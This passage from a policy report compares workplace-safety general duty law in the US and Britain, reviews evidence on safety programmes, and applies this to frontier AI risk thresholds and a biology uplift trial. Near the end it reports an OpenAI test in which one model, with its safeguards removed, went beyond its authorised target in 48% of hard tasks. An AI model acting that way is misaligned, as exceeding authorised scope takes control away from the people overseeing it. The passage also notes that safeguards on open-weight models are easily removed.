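The commission first applied the clause to physical strain in *Pepperidge Farm* (1997), a case about a biscuit factory in Pennsylvania. Workers there lifted 100 lb (45 kg) bags of sugar, and packers on the biscuit lines made an estimated 20,800 repetitive movements in a full rotation through their positions. Over three years, 68 employees developed disorders of the hands and arms, and 16 had surgery for carpal tunnel syndrome.

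The company argued that OSHA could not regulate the packing work because none of its experts could say when repetition becomes dangerous. The commission agreed that nobody knew, but held that this did not matter once people were getting hurt. It distinguished the case from an earlier one about a suspected carcinogen, where the evidence came from animals. It reasoned that a missing threshold matters more when the harm to humans is itself in doubt. The commission thus directly answered the objection that business groups would raise against the ergonomics rule three years later.

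OSHA nevertheless won only half of the case. The commission upheld the citations for heavy lifting because Pepperidge Farm's ergonomist and insurer had warned the company for four years and told it how to fix the problem. For the repetitive work, the commission said that OSHA could require a process: accurate injury records, medical care, analysis of the jobs, training and step-by-step improvements. But the company had already begun one. OSHA also wanted it to slow the lines, add workers, introduce short pauses and rotate people into easier jobs. The commission found that OSHA had not proved that adding workers would materially reduce the hazard, or that the other three measures were feasible. It dismissed 175 alleged violations, for which OSHA had proposed $875,000 in penalties.

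Without a limit, OSHA had to prove that the employer's programme was not good enough. The hearings lasted 62 days and produced more than 11,000 pages of transcript. The commission issued its decision almost nine years after the inspection began.

The company also complained that OSHA was using the company's own safety work against it, which could discourage employers from looking for hazards. The commission accepted that this could be a problem if an employer's voluntary precautions were the only evidence that it knew of a hazard. But it was willing to rely on the company's medical records and on warnings the company had ignored. The distinction matters for any process duty because a good safety programme produces documents that a prosecutor could use. Under this reasoning, an employer faces less legal risk if it acts on the hazards it finds, but it may face even less if it never looks for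 them, unless the law separately requires it to look.

In *Beverly Enterprises* (2000), nursing assistants at five nursing homes lifted or moved residents about 50 times a day, often alone. Many of the residents weighed between 100 and 200 lb (45 to 91 kg). The company's training allowed one assistant to move a resident who was "not too heavy", but the company did not define the phrase. The assistants had lost-time injuries at 3.4 to 7.4 times the rate of other employees at the same homes.

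The commission found a recognised and serious hazard even though no legal limit on lifting existed. It did use numbers, however, because it treated NIOSH's advisory guidance as evidence of the danger. That guidance gave a formula for safe lifting, with an action limit and a maximum three times as high. The parties disagreed about the cost of mechanical hoists and whether they would suit every resident, so OSHA won only in part, and the commission sent the question of feasibility back to a judge.

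### Hazards that depend on someone else's behaviour

In 2010, a killer whale named Tilikum killed a trainer, Dawn Brancheau, at SeaWorld's park in Orlando. OSHA cited the company for letting trainers work close to killer whales during shows, and proposed separating them with barriers or a minimum distance. In *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the citation by two votes to one.

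Nobody could calculate the probability of an attack, and the court did not ask for a figure. SeaWorld's reports of earlier incidents showed that it knew the whales could be dangerous. It had already restricted contact with Tilikum, and after Brancheau's death it kept trainers further from the other whales, which made it hard to argue that keeping them at a distance was infeasible. SeaWorld said that its training methods controlled the risk, but the court found enough evidence that those methods did not.

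Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He compared the shows to professional football and motor racing, where the danger is part of the activity, and thought Congress had not authorised OSHA to redesign such activities. In 2025 OSHA proposed adding a version of his view to its rules. The regulatory agenda reproduced in J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* still lists limiting the clause for "inherently risky professional activities".

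The commission took a similar approach to human violence in March 2019, when it upheld a citation against Integra Health Management after a client with a history of violence stabbed an employee to death. As in the whale case, a known source of danger and an available precaution were enough to uphold the citation. The clause can therefore cover harms that have no dose-response relationship, though both citations came after a death.

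### A heat death that did not prove a hazard

Four days before the Integra ruling, OSHA lost a case over a worker's death from heat. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, an Ohio company with 36 employees, had taken on a temporary worker with existing health problems. On his first day in 2012, he pushed old roofing material off a roof into a dumpster in temperatures between 72°F and 82°F (22°C to 28°C), according to Haynes Boone's *Increased Bar for Establishing Existence of a Heat Hazard*. He collapsed from heatstroke and later died.

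OSHA alleged that Sturgill had not adequately implemented a programme to prevent heat illness, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Commission Issues Decision in A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc*. It proposed a total penalty of $8,820 for this and a second item on training. OSHA was in effect trying to enforce a process duty that no regulation specified.

A judge upheld the citation, relying on a National Weather Service chart that sorts combinations of heat and humidity into four warning levels. The commission reversed the decision in 2019, holding that the chart did not prove a significant risk on that roof, as the National Law Review explains. In *Beverly Enterprises*, by contrast, NIOSH had designed its lifting formula for use at work, and hundreds of accident reports supported it. An advisory number can help prove a hazard under the general duty clause, but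 only if it fits the job and other evidence agrees with it.

Two of the three commissioners went further and criticised OSHA for using the clause instead of writing a heat standard. In a passage quoted by JD Supra, they called the clause a "gotcha" and "catch-all" that often left employers unsure what the law required. According to EHS Daily Advisor, they believed Congress had meant OSHA to set a specific standard once it identified a hazard. The criticism reflects a fair concern for employers, but it is hard on the agency because the courts have made standards so slow to write. The ruling did not end heat citations under the clause. Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners* notes that it depended on very specific facts.

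Still, OSHA rarely uses the general duty clause for heat. It issued at least 348 such citations between 1986 and 2023, about nine a year, according to Inside Climate News' *OSHA proposed heat protections for workers* (2026). Heat killed an average of 34 workers a year between 1992 and 2022. The National Law Review's *OSHA's Heat Program to Expire While Heat Standard Stalls* (2026) reports that OSHA carried out about 7,000 heat inspections from April 2022 to December 2024 but issued only 60 general duty citations. Some of the inspected employers presumably had no serious hazard. But OSHA also sent employers 1,392 letters warning about heat, 23 for every citation, and it typically sends such letters when it sees a danger but does not think it can prove a violation.

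### The federal heat rule in late 2026

NIOSH first recommended a heat standard in 1972, and OSHA proposed one in August 2024. The proposal sets requirements at two levels of the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity. At 80°F (27°C), an employer would have to provide drinking water and cool places to rest, and ease new workers into the heat. At 90°F (32°C), it would also have to give paid 15-minute breaks every two hours and watch workers for symptoms. Every covered employer would need a heat safety plan. The proposal sets no maximum temperature, so work could lawfully continue at 110°F if the employer took these precautions.

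The triggers would have made the Sturgill case much easier to bring. The heat index on the roof probably passed 80°F for part of the day, and OSHA would then have needed to show only that the company left out a required precaution. A temperature limit would fit the hazard less well, because the body adapts to heat over several days. Three-quarters of workplace heat deaths occur in the first week on the job, according to an advocate quoted in Grist's *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*. A limit low enough to protect new workers would stop a lot of work that experienced workers can do safely.

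OSHA's heat rule is not final as of October 2026. The agency plans to publish a revised proposal in December 2026 and take final action in October 2027, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, but neither date is binding. In July 2026 a House of Representatives committee voted along party lines to approve a bill that would block the rule (Wittenberg, 2026, *Panel advances bill to kill worker heat protections*). The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Mark Messmer, calls the rule "one-size-fits-all", the same complaint employers made about the ergonomics standard.

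In the meantime OSHA depends on the general duty clause. In April 2026 it renewed its heat inspection programme for five years and told inspectors to record the heat index, wind and humidity before drafting a citation (National Law Review, *OSHA Revives National Emphasis Program for Heat-Related Illness*, 2026). Seven states, including California, have their own heat rules.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

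Britain's workplace safety law is based on a general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". A similar duty protects other people whom the business might endanger.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An unsupported section of a mine roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The Coal Board argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much. The Court of Appeal replied that only this roadway was at issue, and that the Board had never weighed the danger there against the cost of supports. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between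 the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the money, time and trouble.

If C is the cost of a precaution, B the value of the harm it should prevent and d the factor at which the disproportion becomes gross, then the employer must take the precaution unless:

C > d × B

The courts have never set a value for the disproportion factor, d. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, refers to factors of up to 3 for risks to workers and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public. These figures come from an inquiry into a nuclear power station. Suppose a machine guard costs £25,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £10,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the guard, but with a factor of 3 the employer must spend up to £30,000 to prevent those injuries, so it has to fit the guard.

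If the injuries might be worth between £2,000 and £10,000, the most an employer must spend to prevent them is somewhere between £6,000 and £30,000, and the outcome of a case depends on who has to prove the figure. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, once the prosecution proves that the business exposed someone to a real risk, the employer must show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer that cannot say how large the risk is will struggle to show that the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to it.

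The prosecution also has less to prove than OSHA does. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger to the public was enough, and the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords confirmed that the prosecution does not have to identify each precaution the employer should have taken, although the risk must be more than trivial.

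### Who bears the uncertainty

| | US exposure limit | US general duty clause | British general duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule applies | OSHA proves a significant risk and a feasible limit | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| In each case, the regulator proves | Exposure above the limit | A recognised, serious hazard and a feasible remedy | Exposure to a real risk |
| In each case, the employer proves | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | That it did all that was reasonably practicable |
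| If nobody can prove how large the risk is | OSHA may be unable to set the limit | The citation may fail | The employer may be unable to justify leaving out a precaution |

*Pepperidge Farm* might well have ended differently in Britain. Both sides' experts agreed that repetition contributed to the injuries, but neither side could say how much slower the biscuit lines needed to run. OSHA lost because it could not prove that its remedies were feasible and would work. A British court would have asked the company to show that slower lines or extra workers would cost grossly more than the injuries they might prevent.

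British law is less strict than American law in some respects. Once OSHA has proved its case, an American employer must pay for any effective remedy that does not threaten its survival, while a British employer can refuse one whose cost is grossly disproportionate. Britain also uses numbers. Exposure limits for several hundred substances apply alongside the general duty, and HSE treats an annual risk of death of one in 1,000 as roughly the most that any group of workers should face. Over 45 years this adds up to a risk of about 4%, far above the one in 1,000 that OSHA considers significant. But it is the upper limit of what HSE will tolerate, and employers must still reduce smaller risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

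The main objection to reversing the burden of proof is that it can be unfair. After an accident, it is easy to think of something more the employer could have done, and the employer may be convicted of a crime for omitting a precaution that nobody had suggested beforehand. English courts have partly addressed this by letting employers use evidence that an accident was unforeseeable. HSE usually accepts that an employer has done enough if it follows established good practice for its industry. If a hazard is too new for good practice to exist, the employer must estimate the risk and justify its precautions from scratch.

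## Do mandatory safety programmes reduce injuries?

Studies suggest that requiring employers to run a safety programme can modestly reduce ordinary injuries if inspectors check what employers actually do, but that requiring only a written document achieves very little. The studies mostly compare injury rates before and after employers adopted a programme or received an inspection. A judge does not need this evidence to decide whether an employer ran its programme properly.

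### California's programme rule

California's rule on written injury prevention programmes had been in force for about twenty years before anyone evaluated it. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues did so for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012). Their October 2011 draft describes the methods in more detail, but RAND had not yet formally reviewed it.

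The team first compared California's rate of fatal workplace accidents with the rate elsewhere. If the rule had made workplaces much safer, the rate should have fallen faster in California after 1991, but it fell more slowly. They gave this little weight because many other things affect a state's accident figures.

They then compared inspected workplaces with one another, using records from manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care. Inspectors from Cal-OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, cite employers for breaking the programme rule in about a quarter of inspections. In roughly two-thirds of those inspections, they cite only the basic requirement to have an effective written programme. In about a fifth, they cite a specific duty, such as training workers, finding and correcting hazards, or investigating injuries.

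If the rule's requirements matter for safety, employers that break them should have worse injury records. In two of the three data sets, employers cited for breaching specific duties had worse records before the inspection, especially if they had failed to train workers or investigate accidents. But employers cited only over the written programme had better records than those with no violation.

The team also tracked injury rates after inspections, using figures that employers had reported to federal OSHA. Injury rates fell 22% after a citation for breaching a specific duty, even when no accident had prompted the inspection. They fell 44% after citations for inadequate training. Citations that concerned only the written programme had no effect. Insurance Journal (2012) reports the published result as a fall of more than 20% over two years for employers cited over training, hazard correction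 or accident investigation.

The written document probably made little difference because inspectors often asked only whether the employer had one, so an employer could satisfy them without changing how anyone worked. Some of the employers without a document may also have been running reasonably safe workplaces already, which would fit their better injury records. A citation for poor training, by contrast, meant the inspector had found something the employer was failing to do.

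These results have several weaknesses. Employers cited for specific duties had worse records to begin with, and a workplace that has had an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next, even without an inspection. Mendeloff and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the year of the inspection, but they could not assign citations at random. They also found no effect in a second dataset, based on injury reports to the state's workers' compensation system, though those data were patchy because employers faced no penalty for failing to report. The study left out construction and agriculture, two of the most dangerous industries.

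Even at face value, the benefit to each employer was small, at about one fewer injury a year in a workplace with 100 employees, according to Insurance Journal. Most estimates value a prevented injury at $15,000 to $50,000. John Mendeloff, who led the study, called the effects "real, but not very large" in Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012).

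Few employers experienced even this much. Cal-OSHA inspected between 8,000 and 10,000 of the state's more than 700,000 workplaces each year, and only about 5% of inspections led to a citation for a specific duty. At most 500 workplaces a year were therefore cited, too few to have much visible effect on statewide figures. Other employers didn't seem to comply just because the rule existed. When Cal-OSHA inspected employers for the first time, it was finding as many without an adequate written programme as it had two decades earlier.

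Mendeloff and colleagues suggested that inspectors should keep looking for specific hazards and, when they find one, ask the manager how the programme allowed it to arise. Inspectors in Britain already do something similar with the risk assessments that employers must carry out.

*The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) reports similar results. Injury rates fell no faster at firms with certified safety committees than at other firms. Among participating firms, however, rates fell more at those that complied well with the programme's requirements than at those that complied poorly. This comparison alone cannot prove that compliance caused the difference, because well-managed firms may be better at both complying and preventing injuries.

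### Pollution-prevention planning

Some US states require manufacturers to plan how they will reduce toxic pollution, without telling them how much to reduce it. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, calls this management-based regulation. Each plant must review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures.

States adopted these laws at different times and some never did, so Bennear could compare changes in pollution at plants with and without the duty. Plants with the duty cut their toxic releases more. This is useful evidence for process duties because the companies chose their own targets and still polluted less.

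States that pass such laws may also put pressure on polluters in other ways, so the laws may not account for all of the result. The result also may not carry over to every hazard. A plant can weigh the chemicals it releases, so its managers can see whether the plan is working, and wasting less material may save money. A company that plans against an accident it has never had gets neither benefit.

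### The effect of an inspection

Cal-OSHA randomly chooses some workplaces in high-injury industries to inspect. To isolate the effect of inspections, Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been chosen (*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, 2012). Using data from 1996 to 2006, they found that inspections reduced injuries by about 9% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. They detected no harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival.

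All of these employers had to have a safety programme, whether or not they were inspected. The difference between inspected and uninspected employers therefore measures the effect of adding inspections to the duty, not the effect of the duty alone. Inspectors also look for ordinary violations such as unguarded machines, so the difference does not show how much of the improvement came from the programme.

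The experiment was also less random than the paper's title suggests. Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which Cal-OSHA drew its sample, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rates the evidence as moderate, although it notes that injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections.

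The same three researchers later studied 13,251 of the most dangerous workplaces overseen by federal OSHA, which had used a true lottery to choose which ones to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries serious enough to cause time off work over four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and for those the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, a result this large would still occur about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

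In their published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Part of the difference may come from how the two analyses treat workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later. About a quarter of the workplaces that lost were later inspected, which makes the two groups more alike and hides some of the benefit. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections were likely to help most.

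Reviews of the wider literature find that inspections reduce injuries, but their estimates of the effect differ. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury. The confidence interval runs from 3% to 43%, so this estimate is compatible with the much smaller effects in the federal lottery. Schubert and colleagues report that an earlier review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), estimated the long-term effect of enforcement at only about 5%. The lottery deserves more weight than the 25% figure because in most of the other studies, inspected and uninspected workplaces may have differed from the start.

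Schubert and colleagues found no studies of whether inspections reduce occupational diseases. Many such diseases appear years after exposure, when the worker may have changed jobs several times, so even a common harm can be hard to study if it is slow to appear.

### Certified and voluntary programmes

Many companies adopt a safety programme voluntarily and pay an auditor to certify that it meets an international standard. The main standard for years was OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like a process duty, the standard sets no target for injuries.

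*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied certified US workplaces using certification records from 1995 to 2016. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To try to correct for this, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injury rates changed. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%.

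Danish data cast doubt on that estimate. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified programmes with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower two years before certification, and only 15% lower three years after it.

The Danish workplaces may have been safer all along, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit; the study does not show which. If they improved while preparing, the programme could have worked even though the certificate added nothing. Either way, a customer can reasonably take the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace, but a legislator cannot assume that forcing the remaining employers to get one would have the same result. Employers who join a programme voluntarily are likely to put more effort into it than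 those who are forced to join.

In *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (July 2026), Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod tried to address the same problem in Ontario, where the public workers' compensation insurer gives rebates to firms that complete safety topics. They matched 1,680 participating firms with similar firms that had not joined. Over four years, lost-time injuries, excluding COVID-19, fell by 9% more among firms that joined early and by 11% more among those that joined later. The effect was strongest in manufacturing, at 19%, and did not appear in construction, health care or smaller firms.

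Some of the improvement may come from how injuries are counted. A firm that gives an injured worker light duties instead of sending her home records one fewer lost-time injury, even though she is just as badly hurt. Sivaraj and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that firms that volunteer may differ from others in ways that matching doesn't account for. They cite the Danish study as evidence that certification reduced accidents by 15%, but nearly all of that difference existed before the workplaces were certified.

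When Sivaraj and colleagues included COVID-19 claims, they no longer found a statistically significant effect overall. In their first year, early participants had 23% more lost-time claims than the comparison firms, although this could be chance. The insurer had designed the programme before the pandemic and added topics on the virus only in 2020. Firms worried about infection may also have been keener to join. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how programmes handle new hazards, but it gives no reason to assume that a programme that reduces familiar injuries will also control an unfamiliar hazard.

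### Common injuries and rare disasters

Researchers could find these effects because workplace injuries are common. Suppose 10,000 workers suffer 400 injuries a year. A programme that reduces injuries by 20% would prevent 80. If injuries occur independently, the yearly total typically varies by chance by about 20 (the square root of 400) in either direction, so a fall of 80 is hard to explain as luck.

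Suppose an industry expects one disaster every 50 years, and a programme reduces this risk by the same 20%, to one every 62.5 years. The probability of a decade with no disaster then rises from 82% to 85%. Ten years without a disaster therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the programme works.

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a regulator would have to wait. If a programme reduces harm by a fraction f, the reduction is at least twice the typical effect of chance once the number of events expected without the programme, n, satisfies:

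n ≥ (2/f)²

For a 20% reduction, n is 100 events. The waiting time depends on how often the events happen:

| Harm | Expected events a year | Time to expect 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries among 10,000 workers | 400 | 3 months |
| Injuries at one workplace with 100 workers | 4 | 25 years |
| A disaster expected once in 50 years | 0.02 | 5,000 years |

Real studies need far more events than the formula suggests, because it assumes that the regulator knows the original rate exactly and that nothing else changes. In the federal lottery, 0.8 injuries per workplace were 4% of the total, which implies about 20 serious injuries per workplace and roughly 250,000 across the sample. Even that many were not quite enough to establish a 3% effect. There are also far too few frontier AI developers for such a lottery, even to study only minor incidents.

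Even if a programme prevented every one of these once-in-50-years disasters, the industry would have to go 150 years without one before the probability of doing so by luck fell to 5%.

The injury studies therefore support programme duties for hazards that hurt people often, as long as the regulator has enough inspectors to enforce them. They cannot show how much a programme reduces the risk of a rare disaster, and the 20% figure is not an estimate of that effect. Frequent and rare accidents often have different causes. Training workers to lift properly does nothing about a corroded chlorine pipe, so a chemical plant could have an excellent injury record and still be close to a disaster. But the lack of statistical proof that programmes prevent disasters is not evidence that they fail, because disasters are too rare for the statistics to show even a large effect.

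Regulators can get some information about the risk of a disaster by counting *precursors*, the smaller failures that sometimes lead to one, such as leaks or failed alarms. The expected number of disasters is the number of precursors multiplied by the probability that any one of them leads to a disaster. If a programme halves the number of leaks and that probability stays the same, it also halves the risk from leaks. But a plant might halve its leaks by fixing the easy ones and leaving the dangerous ones. The count can also rise when a programme improves, because staff start to report leaks they used to ignore.

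A disaster can also show that a company's claims were wrong much faster than a period without disasters can show that they were right. Suppose a company claims that its programme limits the risk to one disaster in 1,000 years. If a disaster happens within two years, the regulator has good reason to reject the claim, since the chance of a disaster that soon would be only 0.2% if the claim were true. Two years without a disaster would be poor evidence for the claim, because that would be 96% likely even if the true risk were one disaster in 50 years.

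## Do frontier AI harms have a dose-response relationship, and can the dose be measured?

Noise limits work because a meter can measure the dose and decades of hearing tests link that dose to harm. A limit on AI models would likewise need a measurable quantity and evidence of how harm changes with it. Researchers have several candidates for the quantity but very little evidence of how any of them relates to harm.

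### What the dose would be

A developer can forecast training compute before training starts. Caputo (2025) explained in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that for years, performance improved so steadily with more compute and data that regulators could roughly predict what a new model would be able to do. He warned that this link was weakening because developers had begun to improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. That reasoning uses computation after training, so a threshold for training compute can miss it.

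Later results support his point. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 2026 model's scores on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In one test set-up, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum, although its training compute was the same. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, so more reasoning did not always raise the score.

A score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks, is closer to what matters because it measures what the model did. But most benchmarks use tasks that can be marked automatically, and few dangerous activities resemble such tasks.

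The abilities described in capability thresholds are closest to what people fear, but someone has to judge whether test results show that a model has them. In September 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used five tasks to test how much Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research. It noted that this work was not meant to verify whether the model had crossed any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026).

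The number of people with access is also a kind of dose, at least for accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI lets more people attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, and that accidents may increase even if nobody means any harm. If every laboratory had the same small chance of an accident each year, doubling the number of laboratories would double the expected number of accidents. The risk of deliberate misuse doesn't scale this way, because it comes only from users who intend harm, and one more determined attacker may raise it a lot.

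### From capability to harm

A model causes harm only if a series of conditions is met. The model must have the capability, and someone must have access to it. That person must intend harm, or the model must behave in ways that nobody wanted, which researchers call *misaligned* behaviour. The model's safeguards must then fail, and so must society's other defences.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra describes getting information out of a model as "one small step" towards a biological attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra says it is very hard to test the risk from end to end, so researchers rely on snapshots of individual steps.

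A simple model of misuse multiplies the links together:

Extra attacks per year = A × s × u × d

Here A is the number of people who try to use the model for an attack each year, s is the share of them who get past its safeguards, u is how much the model raises each of those people's chances of producing a weapon, and d is the share of the resulting weapons that society's defences fail to stop. The model's capability affects u directly, but A, s and d depend mostly on the setting.

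Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, and ten people a year try. The figures below are invented to show how the multiplication works:

| Setting | Get past safeguards (s) | Missed by defences (d) | Extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model and guards it well | 5% | 50% | 1 in 400 years |
| Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards | 100% | 50% | 1 in 20 years |
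| The same, but suppliers screen orders for dangerous DNA | 100% | 10% | 1 in 100 years |

The same capability produces 20 times as many attacks in the second setting as in the first. Real attackers would make the difference less predictable, because they can look for the least protected model or supplier.

The second setting is realistic. Guerra's team tested several *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It found that they were comparable to frontier models in capability and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. Once such a model is public, its developer can no longer enforce any controls on it. Defences also change: in late 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If the rules work, they lower d for every model, including those released years ago.

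For misaligned behaviour, the formula replaces the number of attackers with how often the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. This rate need not rise with capability. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that a regulator cannot infer a model's behaviour from its capability score. It is weak evidence that Astra is safe in general, because the test was the developer's own and covered only one kind of situation.

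### How a risk threshold could justify a capability threshold

A developer can estimate capability by giving a model tasks and scoring the results. To estimate risk, it also needs information about the other steps between capability and harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody has all of this information, because companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on attackers and society's weak points. There have also been few incidents to learn from, so most estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement.

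They propose using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. The regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a *risk model*, a map of the pathways from a capability to harm, and uses it to work out the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

With the formula above, the calculation takes one line. If society will accept R extra attacks a year, the most the model may add to an attacker's chance of success is:

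u = R / (A × s × d)

Suppose R is one attack in 1,000 years. In the invented example, the well-guarded model could then raise an attacker's chances by 0.4 percentage points, but the downloadable one by only 0.02. DNA screening would raise the second figure to 0.1. The dangerous level of capability therefore depends on the safeguards and the state of the world. A capability threshold that ignores these will be too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

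The calculation is unreliable if its inputs are uncertain. If A could be anywhere between 1 and 100, the permitted capability also varies by a factor of 100. R is no easier to agree on, because it is a moral choice. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

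The right baseline for measuring a model's contribution is also unclear. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count only the *marginal risk*, the amount a model adds to an existing danger such as cyberattacks. But the baseline could be a world without AI or one in which competitors already offer similar models. If every developer includes its competitors' models in the baseline, each can claim to add almost no risk while the total keeps growing.

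Companies have an incentive to estimate low as well. One remedy is to have a different expert estimate each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They also noticed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and rarely how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, but it was an understandable place to start given how little anyone knew about A and d.

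### A trial in a biology laboratory

The closest thing to a dose-response experiment on AI misuse is a randomised trial of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use both language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

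The trial came close to isolating u. The participants were paid to try, the laboratory was already equipped, and the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Differences between the groups should therefore reflect how much the models helped.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is almost no evidence of whether the models helped, because the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have made success much less likely or more than doubled it.

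Other results were more favourable to the models. About 69% of participants with access to the models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with access also got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the team devised it after seeing the results.

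The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models gave no help, though it counts against a very large effect.

Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues wrote that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship". That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the interval for the effect of heavier use was wide and participants chose how much to use the models, so those who were stuck may have asked more questions. The comparison also treated the amount of use as the dose, while a regulator setting a capability threshold needs to know what happens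 when the model improves.

### What the trial means for later models

The trial compared two doses, no AI and the AI of mid-2025, so it cannot show the shape of the dose-response curve. Researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with several generations of models to find it.

A reanalysis of the trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that newer models would help more. It examined the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and the right method before starting practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. But many had also requested wrong ones, and laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 ended up with a workable plan. Twelve of them succeeded.

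Of the 29 people with a good plan, 12 succeeded (41%), so bad advice looks like a large part of the problem. If 56 people had had a good plan and only 12 had succeeded (21%), lack of practical skill would look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. But the 41% is not a forecast for newer models, because people who spotted a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work.

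In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that inexperience is a weak defence, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. However, the trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Both groups also rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, which suggests that novices were held back partly by not having seen the tasks demonstrated.

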